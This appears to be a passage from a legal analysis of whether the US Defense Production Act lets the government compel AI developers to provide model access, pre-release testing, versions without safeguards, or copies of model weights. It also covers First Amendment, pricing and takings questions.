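A developer's best First Amendment claim would be against an order to retrain a model. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create websites celebrating marriages she objected to. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) applies the case to Anthropic, which writes a long statement of values, called a constitution, and trains Claude on it. During training, the company's researchers make many judgments, such as whether the model refuses too many requests and when to stop before it becomes preachy. In Özden's view, both the writing and the training are expression, so the government cannot make Anthropic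 redo them with values it rejects.

*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) notes that developers build many safeguards into a model through training rather than adding them to a finished product as filters. Removing those safeguards therefore produces a different system. The values a company trains into its model are also arguably expressive choices.

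This claim has weaknesses. Both sides in *303 Creative* agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what makes a product expressive. A developer that gave less thought to its model's character than Anthropic does would have less expression to protect. Rozenshtein notes that the Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) treated some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Still, an order to change a model's values because officials dislike them would target the content of those values, and courts are most suspicious of such orders.

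Copying weights is different because the developer creates nothing new. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, since engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, while no one discusses a model's trillions of parameters one at a time. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine reads. By their account, a federal appeals court declined to treat object code as speech in *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case that is not binding precedent.

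Özden, by contrast, regards weights as the finished expressive work, much like the wedding website. Even if a court agreed, *303 Creative* is about forcing someone to create a work. A developer that delivered a copy of an existing file would express only what it had already chosen to express, and few people would mistake the government's later use of the file for the developer's own speech. The objection to delivering weights is therefore probably weak.

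Hosted testing raises the question of whose speech a model's answers are. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and others filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit over its designation as a supply chain risk. According to Özden, the brief treats a model's outputs as protected speech, relying on a 1943 decision that schools cannot force students to salute the flag. If the outputs are protected, a developer could object to running its model for government testers, because its own machines would produce the answers. But it could not object on the same ground to handing over the weights, because the government would then run the model. The theory would therefore give developers more protection against hosted testing than against handing over the weights, even though testing is the less intrusive demand.

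Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects a model's output as the speech of the person using the model rather than the developer's, and in a government test that person works for the government. An order for testing also need not depend on what values a model has. Özden expects courts to apply light review to content-neutral AI rules, such as duties to publish a safety framework or report incidents, and stricter review if the only way to comply is to retrain the model. A testing order would probably get the lighter review too. The developer would have a stronger objection if the testers demanded a version without safeguards that the developer would have to train.

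The doubts about retraining could still help a developer that faced only a demand for weights. When a statute has two plausible readings and one raises serious constitutional problems, courts often choose the other. Orenstein relied on this principle in the New York case and cited a Supreme Court decision that applies it even when the constitutional problem does not affect the party in court. A developer could argue that a court should not read section 101 to cover anything a company is capable of doing, because that reading would also cover retraining. This may be the most useful form of the First Amendment argument, although a judge could avoid the problem more simply by holding that section 101 covers existing files but not new training.

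### Orders that go beyond the statute

If a court adopted the narrow reading, the President could not easily rely on his general constitutional powers to order anything the Act did not cover. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have treated as the main guide, that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will. An order outside section 101 would at best have no support from Congress. A developer could also argue that it went against Congress's will, since Congress limited the Act in several ways and let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. Lee and colleagues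 think an order to redesign a model's safeguards would raise this problem.

### Whether safety oversight is defense production

Even an order for something a developer already sells must promote the national defense, and some critics doubt that AI safety oversight does. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) made this argument against President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report on their models.

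Mehra argued that Presidents had used the Act to obtain tangible goods in active or foreseeable crises, from minerals in the Korean War to COVID-19 vaccines. The 2023 order instead collected information. Its purposes included preventing discrimination and disinformation, helping people recognize AI-generated content, and protecting workers. AI was also not in short supply, since the market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order. Mehra objected on similar grounds to Trump's use of the Act to keep meat plants open during the pandemic and to Biden's use of it for baby formula. Baker, who supports using the Act for AI, concedes that AI is not "a defense function or weapon" but a "universal capacity."

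The objection is weaker against a rated order under section 101 than against the reporting rules. Section 101(a), unlike section 101(b), does not require a shortage, and the Act's definition of national defense covers cyber-based infrastructure. If the Defense Department wants to test a model before soldiers rely on it, the connection to defense is clear.

Mehra accepts that the President can use the Act for AI if an order has a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, addresses a specific and identifiable threat, and serves a tangible defense need. The first condition comes from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court considered how closely a President's order must relate to the purposes of a procurement law. An order to test whether a model could break into a power company's control systems would probably meet all three conditions, but an order to check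 a model for bias or for unspecified future dangers probably would not.

One of Mehra's examples of a lawful order would require developers to train and evaluate their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. Such an order would satisfy Mehra's concern about the Act's purpose. But if it rested on section 101, the training requirement would still fail on the narrow reading unless the developer already sold that kind of training.

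## Which forms of testing and weight delivery count as an existing product or service

Under both the broad and narrow readings of section 101, a developer must accept a rated order for something it already supplies. The readings differ on orders for anything else, so a dispute could depend on how a court describes what the government has ordered.

The DPAS rule on optional rejection lets a company refuse an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless Commerce directs otherwise, but it does not specify how narrowly the item or service should be described. Officials can usually describe a demand broadly enough to match something the developer sells, such as "use of the company's models". The developer can usually add details until the description matches nothing it sells, for example by specifying the model version, the computer it runs on and the filters to be removed.

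The government might plausibly make five demands of a developer:

1. Priority use of a released model. An agency uses a model the developer already sells, ahead of other customers.
2. Hosted testing of an unreleased model. Government testers use a model that is not on sale, and the developer hands over no copy.
3. Testing with safeguards removed. The testers get a version that refuses few requests or none, and the developer's staff help them use it.
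4. A sealed copy. The developer installs the model on government computers, with technical locks that let officials run it but not open, copy or change the weights.
5. An unrestricted copy. The developer hands over the weights for the government to run, copy and retrain as it likes.

Rozenshtein distinguishes between demands for an existing product on changed terms and demands for a new product. He thinks the government can rely on the Act's broad language about conditions for the first kind, but that the Act's text does not clearly authorize the second. He applied this distinction to the two demands that seemed most likely in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, dropping usage restrictions from a contract and retraining a model. Applying it to testing and to copies of weights takes some extrapolation.

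### Priority use of a released model

The government would describe this demand as an order for the same product everyone else gets, delivered first. Rozenshtein calls this kind of priority the Act's "workhorse" and considers the authority well established. The Defense Department uses it routinely, giving a DO rating to about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker.

The developer could object only to parts of the order that go beyond what it already sells. For example, if an agency wanted processors set aside for its sole use, and the developer sold no such arrangement to anyone, the developer could refuse that part. Otherwise, the government's description is much stronger.

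The question becomes harder if the agency wants the released model without the developer's usage restrictions. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue that the model has the same weights and capabilities, so only the contract has changed. He expects the developer to reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted service. He quotes Charlie Bullock's view that neither argument is "a slam dunk", though he thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

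Whether a form of testing or weight delivery counts as an existing product or service may depend on the developer. According to Rozenshtein, by February 2026 other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. A company that already supplies its model to the Defense Department on those terms could hardly argue that another agency was asking for a new product.

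Officials faced a similar question in 1990 over thionyl chloride, a chemical with many industrial and agricultural uses. The Roanoke Times' *Pentagon Demanding Chemical* (1990) reported that its only commercial producers in the United States, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to sell it to the Defense Department, which needed it to make nerve gas. A Mobay spokesman told Time that it was "not ethical" to be involved in things that could end up in chemical weapons. The Army needed 160,000 pounds by June, and government officials said they could use the Defense Production Act to compel the sale. They evidently considered the chemical the same product regardless of how the buyer used it.

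That view is useful evidence of what officials thought, but not of the law. Commerce was still reviewing the matter in March. In September, GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, still listed the supply of thionyl chloride as a problem, and by then the United States had agreed with the Soviet Union to stop making chemical weapons. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a drum of thionyl chloride is the same whoever buys it, while a developer that hosts a model may filter and monitor its use every day. Such a developer therefore has a somewhat better argument than the chemical companies had that its restrictions are part of what it sells.

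### Hosted testing of an unreleased model

Several developers already let the government test models before release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover evaluations before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

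These agreements are good evidence that developers give the government access to unreleased models, but they do not establish who holds the weights. NIST writes that developers "provide" CAISI with models, which could mean sending the weights or just giving CAISI an account. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Some of those tests may need a copy of the model on machines outside the developer's control, since a classified system would not normally connect to a developer's ordinary servers. NIST's announcement does not specify who holds the weights in such tests or whether the testers can inspect them.

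If the government placed a rated order for hosted testing, it would argue that the developer already performs this service. The developer would argue that its work with CAISI is a research collaboration it chose to join, involving a model it does not offer to any customer. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) calls the earlier agreements "voluntary", and NIST mentions no payment under the new ones. The dispute would therefore depend partly on whether unpaid, voluntary testing counts as a service performed.

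The wording of the exception favors the government because it refers to a service "not performed", and a company can perform a service for free. A developer that has repeatedly set up access for CAISI's testers, answered their questions and kept the model running has performed a service. The developer can also use the exception only if it "does not discriminate among customers", so it would have trouble hosting tests for Commerce while refusing the same tests to the Defense Department.

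The wording around the exception favors the developer because it refers to suppliers, customers, orders and terms of sale, which suggest a business transaction. A carmaker that lends a prototype to a safety laboratory, for example, is not in the business of supplying prototypes. Reading the exception against the developer would also give developers a reason to stop volunteering, since helping CAISI once would let any authorized agency compel the same help later.

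A developer could also argue that it may refuse under the exception for items it makes only for its own use, which depends on its orders and sales in the past two years. Free tests under a voluntary agreement probably count as neither. Because the rule lets a company refuse "in any of the following cases", the developer could win this argument even if it lost the one about services performed. Even if a court treated past tests as sales, the developer would have to provide the government with only roughly as much testing as it had sold.

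But the argument requires the item to be only for the developer's own use. It works much better for a model that the developer keeps indefinitely for its own researchers than for one it plans to launch next month, which is closer to a product awaiting sale than to in-house equipment.

The government might also make the weak argument that this exception does not cover services, because Commerce's version refers to an "item", whereas the Transportation and Agriculture Departments' rules in the eCFR refer to an "item or service". But since 2024, Commerce's rules have allowed "item" to mean materials, services or facilities.

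The government has the better case against a developer that regularly hosts tests for CAISI and is preparing the model for release, but the developer has the better case if it has never hosted such tests or if the model is for internal use only. Oddly, this would give the government the least power over the companies that cooperate least and the models that outsiders know least about.

An agency might avoid having to force a developer to accept an order by putting a priority rating on tests the developer has already agreed to run. Baker finds it clear that the Act requires companies to prioritize existing contracts. The rating would work only if the agreement committed the developer to particular tests. If the developer could decline each one, there would be no work to prioritize. CAISI's testing would also have to support an approved defense program, and the Secretary of Commerce cannot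 give that approval.

### Testing with safeguards removed

Testers often want to know what a model can do without its safeguards, since a criminal or a foreign government might get around them. NIST states that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose. If the government ordered a developer to deliver such a version, it would therefore describe the order as more of what CAISI already receives, while the developer would call it a special version, built for one tester and released under conditions the developer controls.

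Which description is better depends largely on how the developer would have to remove the safeguards:

- If the safeguard is a separate filter that checks requests and answers, the developer can switch it off for the testers' account. The model stays the same, so the demand looks like a change of terms.
- If the developer has trained the model to refuse, it may still have a version without that training, perhaps one saved at an earlier stage or made for its own tests. That version exists, but the developer may never have supplied it to anyone.
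- If no such version exists, the developer would have to train one. Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than a model with fewer contractual restrictions does.

A developer that has already given CAISI a version without safeguards would find it hard to refuse the same version to another agency. The developer's next model is a harder case because the developer may have to make a new version of it. The government could argue that rated orders often cover goods a company has not yet built, and that a truck maker cannot refuse an order just because it has not yet assembled the trucks. This argument is fair if the developer routinely makes a version without safeguards for every major model, but much weaker if it has done so only once, as a favor.

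The government could also order help from the developer's staff, some of which developers already provide. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply models to the national laboratories and promised safety consultations with its security-cleared researchers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). Setting up accounts, explaining how the model works and fixing faults are ordinary support for business software, so a developer that provides them to large customers could not easily call them a new service.

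The developer would have a better objection if the agency wanted its engineers to write new testing software or spend weeks tuning the model to perform as well as possible on a weapons task, because few customers would have bought anything similar. The developer might also have no staff with the clearances needed for classified tests. It then could not support those tests by the delivery date and would have to propose a later one.

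On the whole, the government has the stronger argument when it orders a version that the developer has already shared, with the support the developer usually gives, but the weaker one when an order would require any new training or custom engineering.

### A sealed copy on government computers

The best public example of a leading developer's model running on government hardware is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the Energy Department. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer with Microsoft's help. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network later that year. By August 2025, the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory's director called this the first use of OpenAI's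 reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind.

Because o3 runs on Venado's own processors, a copy of its weights must be on the machine. Los Alamos is therefore a clear case of a developer placing weights on a government computer. It is unclear whether OpenAI also lets the government inspect them, because neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said in its announcement whether laboratory staff can open or copy the files, or whether OpenAI or Microsoft encrypts them. OpenAI did say that it would review uses in nuclear security work carefully and selectively, which suggests that it kept some say over how the laboratories use the model.

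Suppose the Defense Department now ordered OpenAI to install a sealed copy of a released model on one of the department's supercomputers. The government would describe this as the same service OpenAI provided at Los Alamos. OpenAI would argue that the Los Alamos installation does not by itself make installation a standard product, because it was a research partnership negotiated over months for one unusual machine, and a new site would need new engineering.

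The government's argument here is stronger than OpenAI's. Most business software needs some installation work at each new site, and a supplier that has done this work once for a government customer has already performed the service. o3 was already a commercial product when Los Alamos began running it, so the government's argument would be weaker for an unreleased model.

The developer's description is stronger when it serves its models only over the internet. The exception depends on what the company receiving the order supplies, so OpenAI's work at Los Alamos does not show what a competitor supplies. Selling access to a hosted model is also a different kind of service from installing it elsewhere, just as streaming films to subscribers is different from installing copies in their homes.

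Many developers may fall between these two cases. A model can run on a classified network while its weights stay in a data center operated by a cloud company, so the government uses the model without holding a copy. Selling to classified customers therefore does not show that a developer supplies copies. But if a developer sells a packaged model for sites with no outside connection, the weights must be on site for the model to work. An order for a sealed copy would closely match something that developer already sells.

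### An unrestricted copy of the weights

The government would have its best argument for obtaining an unrestricted copy of the weights if the developer already installs a locked copy on government machines. Officials could then say that removing the locks changes only the terms, because the file is the same. Rozenshtein expects the government to argue similarly about usage restrictions, that a model with the same weights and capabilities is the same product.

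The developer can reasonably answer that a sealed copy and an unrestricted copy are different products. The buyer of a sealed copy can only use the model, while the buyer of an unrestricted copy can also retrain it, remove its safeguards, make further copies and study how the developer built it. A developer might sell sealed copies for years without ever considering selling unrestricted ones. A developer that removes a usage restriction from a hosted model can still update the model or shut it off, but it loses that control over a copy once it hands over the weights.

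The government could point to other cases in which the developer has transferred weights. Developers often run their models on cloud companies' machines, so officials might argue that the developer already supplies weights to those companies. This argument is weak if the cloud company only stores and runs the model for the developer, since a manufacturer doesn't supply goods to a warehouse by storing them there. The argument is stronger if the cloud company sells the model to its own customers under a license from the developer. Even then, the license may not let the cloud company inspect or retrain the weights.

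A developer that publishes the weights of some models has supplied those weights, and the government can download them like anyone else. That does not mean the developer supplies the weights of its other models. To count those as an existing product, officials would have to define the product as "model weights" in general, which is about as broad as defining a drug company's product as "molecules".

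The developer's description is strongest for this demand, unless the developer has already sold an unrestricted copy of the same model. If that description holds, the government would probably need Commerce to direct the developer to accept the order. Commerce has issued such directions before. In one letter, the U.S. Department of Commerce (1972) cited section 101 and directed a supplier to accept a DO-rated order for 3,000 pounds of Aroclor 1242, an industrial chemical, and to ship 600 pounds a week. But Aroclor was an established commercial product, so the letter is little help in deciding whether Commerce can direct a company to supply something it has never sold.

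### Tests for chemical and biological dangers

Section 104(b) limits the Act's use to compel help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities, which could affect some of these demands. The President or a cabinet-level designee can authorize an exception, but the designee cannot delegate that decision.

According to the U.S. Code, Congress added the clause on October 28, 1992. That was about two and a half years after Occidental and Mobay refused to sell thionyl chloride to the Army. The timing suggests a connection, though the text does not mention the dispute. Selling the Army an ingredient for nerve gas would assist in producing a chemical weapon, so under the clause an ordinary rated order could no longer compel the sale.

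Tests of AI models for chemical and biological dangers fit the clause less well. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned one such test to measure how much GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and speech as well as text, helped experts carry out and troubleshoot laboratory work. The experts would follow a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials, according to Los Alamos, so they would not make a weapon or learn to make one.

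A developer could still rely on the breadth of the clause, which covers assisting "in any way" as well as "other involvement". A test of a model without safeguards might produce detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, and officials would learn which models were best at producing them. The government would reply that "warfare capabilities" means the ability to wage chemical or biological war, and that finding out whether a commercial product endangers the public does not give anyone that ability. The government's reading is more natural for most tests, especially those that use harmless stand-ins. It is weaker if the testers ask the model to design real agents and then make those agents to check the results, even if the research is defensive.

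An unrestricted copy raises a different problem, because the developer would not know what the government later did with it. If an order stated that the weights were for a program to develop chemical weapons, section 104(b) would plainly apply. If the order was for general military use, the developer would struggle to show that delivery itself assisted such a program. The link was clearer for thionyl chloride, an ingredient of a specific weapon, than it would be for a general-purpose model with thousands of other uses.

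The clause mainly affects who can authorize compelled tests. A cabinet secretary whom the President had designated could authorize compelled help that fell within the clause, but a contracting officer or the director of CAISI could not. The clause does not restrict voluntary work. An agency could therefore send a rated order for cybersecurity tests in the usual way, and either get high-level approval for the biological tests or keep running them under the agreements that developers have already signed.

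## Terms of sale, price and payment

A developer that has to accept a rated order does not have to accept every term the government writes into it. Under the DPAS rule on optional rejection, a company may refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment." Another rule bars the company from charging more for a rated order than for comparable unrated orders, or imposing different terms. Together, these rules give the government roughly the deal that other customers get. They are easy to apply to a released model with a posted price, but hard to apply to an unrestricted copy of weights that no one has ever bought.

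The government's protection is also more secure than the developer's. The developer's right to insist on its usual terms comes from a rule that Commerce can override, while the ban on discriminating against rated orders is in the Act itself. Section 707 bars companies from charging higher prices or imposing different terms for rated orders than for "other generally comparable orders or contracts." It does not stop the government from asking for better terms than other customers get.

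### Whose terms count

The DPAS rules do not define "regularly established terms," and FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* repeats the phrase without explaining it. The phrase most naturally means the seller's terms, since the buyer must "meet" them. The Agriculture Department's version in the eCFR supports this reading. It uses the same phrase for optional rejection, but elsewhere requires a company to reject an order if federal law prohibits the company from meeting "the terms of the order," which are the buyer's.

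The Defense Department has standard terms of its own. In January 2026, according to Rozenshtein, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On the natural reading, that language cannot replace a developer's regular terms just because the department uses it everywhere. But a developer that signs such a contract will find it harder to argue later that its own restrictions are a regular term for military customers.

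"Regularly" also suggests that the company must apply a term in practice. The Congressional Research Service (2026) contrasts Anthropic's ban on using its models to develop or design weapons with reports that the government used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. If a developer knew of forbidden uses and let them continue, officials could argue that the ban was not a regular term. The reports do not show that Anthropic did this, since helping with a raid does not necessarily involve developing or designing a weapon.

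The exception, if read literally, would let some software companies refuse almost any federal order. Commercial licenses often require the customer to cover, without limit, the seller's losses from lawsuits. A federal agency generally cannot promise this because it could commit money Congress has not appropriated. A company that already sells to agencies has usually dropped such clauses from those contracts, so it is fairer to compare an order's terms with the company's usual terms for government customers. That comparison could help a developer whose government contracts already contain its usage policy, as Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon did.

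### Terms of sale or part of the product

A developer's restrictions might be terms of sale or part of the product. The developer has grounds to refuse under DPAS in either case, so the distinction matters only if Commerce overrides the refusal. If the restrictions are terms of sale, Commerce is directing the developer to deliver something it already sells, which even the narrow reading of section 101 permits. Commerce needs the broad reading to direct delivery if the restrictions are part of the product.

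A practical test is whether the buyer could break the restriction without altering what it received. By this test, a written usage policy is a term, because an agency could ignore it and the model would work the same way. So is a duty to keep test results or technical documents confidential. A filter that blocks certain requests is part of the service. Security requirements could be either. A promise to keep weights only on approved machines is a term, while encryption that prevents the weights from running anywhere else is part of what the developer delivers.

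Bans on copying are harder to classify because software companies sell permission to copy. Stanford Fair Use's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US* describes how the Navy first bought licenses to install a company's software on 100 computers. In 2012 it switched to a license that allowed installation on more machines but only 20 users at a time, a limit that a tracking program called Flexera was meant to enforce. Flexera did not limit use, and the software ended up on more than 429,000 Navy computers. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in many money claims against the government, held that using Flexera was a condition of the license and that the Navy had infringed the company's copyright by not using it.

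The government could cite the case to show that limits on use are conditions attached to a product rather than part of it, since the code was the same under both licenses. But the Navy had made two different purchases, distinguished by how widely it could use the code. That supports the developer's argument that sealed and unrestricted copies are different products, so a ban on copying is more plausibly part of the product than a confidentiality clause is.

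Commerce would have little precedent for dictating terms. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an expert named Dodge said that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. Section 101 mentions conditions in its allocation clause but not in its acceptance clause, so officials who wanted to rewrite a contract might prefer an allocation order.

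An agency might instead accept the developer's terms and try to remove them later. Under section 700.16, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 15*, an amendment that significantly alters the supplier's schedule counts as a new rated order, which the supplier may accept or reject. Deleting a usage restriction would not usually alter the schedule. However, among the changes the section lists as not creating a new order, the only one that fits is a change both sides agree on, so the agency would probably need the developer's consent or a new order. Developers have good reason to settle these points at the start, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) adds the Anthropic dispute to the issues that lawyers should discuss with AI companies new to defense work.

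### Orders with nothing to compare

A developer that has never sold an unrestricted copy of its weights has no regular terms for one. If it wrote terms to deter a single buyer, such as a $50 billion price and a ban on military use, they would hardly be "regularly established." A better ground for refusal would be that the developer does not supply the item.

The nondiscrimination rule does not help the government much either, because there is no comparable order to set the price. Officials might instead use the price of the nearest substitute, such as a license that lets a cloud company sell access to the model, or a sealed copy the developer has installed for another agency. The Act's phrase "generally comparable" allows a somewhat looser comparison than Commerce's "comparable unrated orders." But neither substitute includes the right to retrain the model and make further copies, so the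 developer could charge more for that right without discriminating.

Hosted testing of an unreleased model raises the opposite problem, because the closest comparison may be a free test. If a developer has let CAISI test its models without payment, an agency could argue that any charge for a rated test exceeds the price of a comparable unrated one. The developer has the better argument, because the rule compares the prices a company charges its customers, and free access for a research partner is a poor guide to what the government should pay for a test it compels.

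DPAS has one limit that does not depend on comparisons, which is that an agency may not use a rated order to obtain "a greater quantity of the item than needed." If an agency says it wants a month of testing, a developer could argue that a permanent copy of the weights is more than the agency needs. This argument is only moderately strong because one copy is the smallest quantity of weights anyone can order. The agency could also explain that it needs the weights to run tests on a classified network or inspect the model's internal workings.

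A developer could also ask Commerce for an adjustment or exception. According to CustomsMobile, section 700.80 allows such a request if an order causes "undue or exceptional hardship" that others in similar situations do not generally suffer, or if the result would be contrary to the Act's intent. A developer that had to build a secure transfer system for one agency might qualify on the first ground. But the official deciding the request would work for the department that had directed the company to accept the order.

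### Who pays

Section 101 lets the President place orders but provides no money to pay for them. Section 304 limits the Act's own fund to Title III. The agency that wanted the weights or the testing would have to pay from its own appropriation, and Congress would have to have made that money available for the purpose. The Defense Department could probably pay for testing from its research or operating budget. A small civilian testing office would have more trouble paying for a copy of frontier weights.

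Officials also may not commit money that Congress has not appropriated. This limit, in section 1341 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, is the core of the Antideficiency Act. Congress exempted Title III purchases from most other legal limits but expressly kept this one. Title I contains no exemption, so an order under section 101 must comply with all of these limits. If the agency lacked the funds, it would also be "unable" to meet the developer's terms of payment, so the developer could refuse the order.

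A rated order is otherwise much like any other government contract. Subpart 11.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, refers contracting officers to DPAS for rules on accepting, rejecting and scheduling orders. Section 704(b) of the Act requires procurement regulations issued under the Act to conform to governmentwide policy. The contracting officer therefore normally has to find that a price is fair and reasonable, often by checking what the seller charges other customers. If the parties need more time to settle the price, the government can sometimes let work begin under a preliminary contract. A compelled order can still have an agreed price, as General Motors' ventilator contract did in 2020.

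Davidson's proposed amendment in the U.S. House would require agencies buying software with money appropriated under the Act to choose commercial off-the-shelf products unless none met their needs, cost less or was practical to buy. A hosted model might qualify as off-the-shelf, but weights that no one sells would not. The rule would not apply if the Defense Department paid for a section 101 order from its ordinary budget.

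### The bar on price controls

Under section 104(a), the Act does not authorize wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. A single rated order is not a price control, because price controls limit what sellers may charge across a market. The nondiscrimination rule is not a price control either, because the company chooses what to charge its other customers and the government pays the same.

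The bar could matter more if there were no other customers. Suppose an agency ordered a copy of the weights for $1 and Commerce directed the developer to accept. The government would argue that a buyer who names a price is not regulating prices. The developer would answer that the government is controlling the price because, unlike an ordinary buyer, it can force a sale at the price it sets.

The developer's answer is convincing when the agency offers only a token sum. It is weaker if the agency offers a price it can justify, because section 104(a) doesn't entitle a company to whatever it asks. The section also contains no method for setting a fair price, so a developer that thought the offer too low would still have to prove what the weights were worth.

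### Pricing a test and pricing a copy

An example shows how much harder it is to price weights than testing. All the numbers in it are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure use. An agency orders a hosted test of 200,000 exchanges, each with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. The 4 billion input tokens cost $40,000, and the 1 billion output tokens cost $50,000. The developer also provides 300 hours of engineers' help at $400 an hour, which adds $120,000 and brings the total to $210,000. The parties might argue about the engineers' hours, but the developer's billing system records the token use.

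Now suppose the agency orders an unrestricted copy of the same model's weights. The developer spent $2 billion on the model, including research and failed attempts, and the final training run accounted for $300 million of that. It expects the model to earn $6 billion in profit. A cloud company pays the developer $200 million a year for the right to sell access. The two sides might value the copy as follows:

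| Method | Government's figure | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| License fee | $40 million: two years of internal use at $20 million a year | $1 billion: five years at the cloud company's rate |
| Development cost | $30 million: one tenth of the final training run | $2 billion: everything spent on the model |
| Lost income | $30 million: a 1% chance of a leak that destroys half the expected profit | $600 million: a 20% chance of the same leak |

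The highest figure is about 67 times the lowest, though both sides accept the same facts about the company. Development cost is probably the weakest measure because the developer keeps its model and can still sell it. The license fee is based on a real transaction, but the cloud company did not buy the right to retrain the model, and the agency does not want to resell access. Lost income comes closest to what the developer stands to lose, but it depends on the chance of a leak, which neither side can estimate with much confidence.

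The Navy case shows how far apart such figures can be. The software company Bitmanagement demanded $85 million, and the trial court awarded $154,400, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Affirms COFC Decision Limiting Infringement Damages to Copies of Software* (2025). Spread over 429,000 computers, the demand comes to about $198 per copy and the award to about 36 cents. The trial court based the award on the license the two sides would have agreed on in a hypothetical negotiation, and it counted uses of the software instead of copies. The Federal Circuit upheld the result in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. US* (2025).

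Basing compensation on the number of uses would favor the government in a dispute over weights, since a few dozen testers might be the only people to run the model. But the developer's loss would come mainly from having a copy outside its control, even if it was rarely used. A developer could argue that weights therefore differ from the Navy's software, since most copies of that software apparently went unused without hurting the seller.

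In July 2026, the Federal Circuit decided a second software case, which concerns the date of valuation. IP Update's *Book of wisdom has limits* (2026) explains that 4DD had licensed software for connecting military health databases, and that the license allowed the government a single backup copy. A trial court awarded 4DD $12.7 million after the government exceeded the license. The Federal Circuit approved the use of a hypothetical negotiation but vacated part of the decision, partly because the trial court had assumed the negotiators knew about later events. The date would matter a great deal for weights, because a model can lose much of its value when a better one appears. A court that followed this approach would ask what the weights seemed to be worth at the time of the hypothetical negotiation, even if a competitor released a better model a month later.

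Both cases concern copyright infringement by agencies that exceeded their licenses, whereas a valid order under section 101 would authorize the delivery. They still show how judges price software when the buyer and seller never agreed on a price.

### Weights as property

If the government paid too little for the weights, the developer could claim just compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it when the government takes private property for public use. The leading case on secret business information is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to use such data when evaluating competitors' applications and to disclose much of it to the public.

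The Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. It used a definition that covers any "formula, pattern, device or compilation of information" that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. A developer's secret weights seem to fit this definition easily, but the developer loses the property right if it publishes them, as any owner does who discloses a trade secret to the public.

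The government would point out that the developer keeps its own copy. The developer has a good answer in *Monsanto*, where the Court considered it irrelevant that the data remained useful to Monsanto after disclosure, because the secret's value lay in keeping competitors from using it. But that reasoning helps a developer less if the government keeps the weights on a secure machine and shows them to no one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, thought it important to distinguish public disclosure from use entirely within the agency. A developer's claim would be much larger if the government shared the weights with a contractor that also builds AI models.

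The takings question depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From October 1972 through September 1978, the law explicitly guaranteed protection for trade secrets, so using or disclosing them in violation of that guarantee could be a taking. After that, Monsanto had notice from the law of how the agency could use its data, and chose to submit it in return for permission to sell pesticides. The Court found no taking of data submitted before October 1972 or after September 1978.

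The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, long before AI developers trained their models, but its age gives the government only a weak argument that they were on notice. Monsanto volunteered its later data in exchange for a benefit, while a developer under a rated order would have no choice. Section 101 also does not mention secret information, and the government has no settled practice of demanding weights that should have led a developer to expect this. The argument would be better for weights that a developer had given CAISI voluntarily, unless CAISI had agreed to use them only for testing. That agreement would be an explicit assurance much like the one that protected Monsanto.

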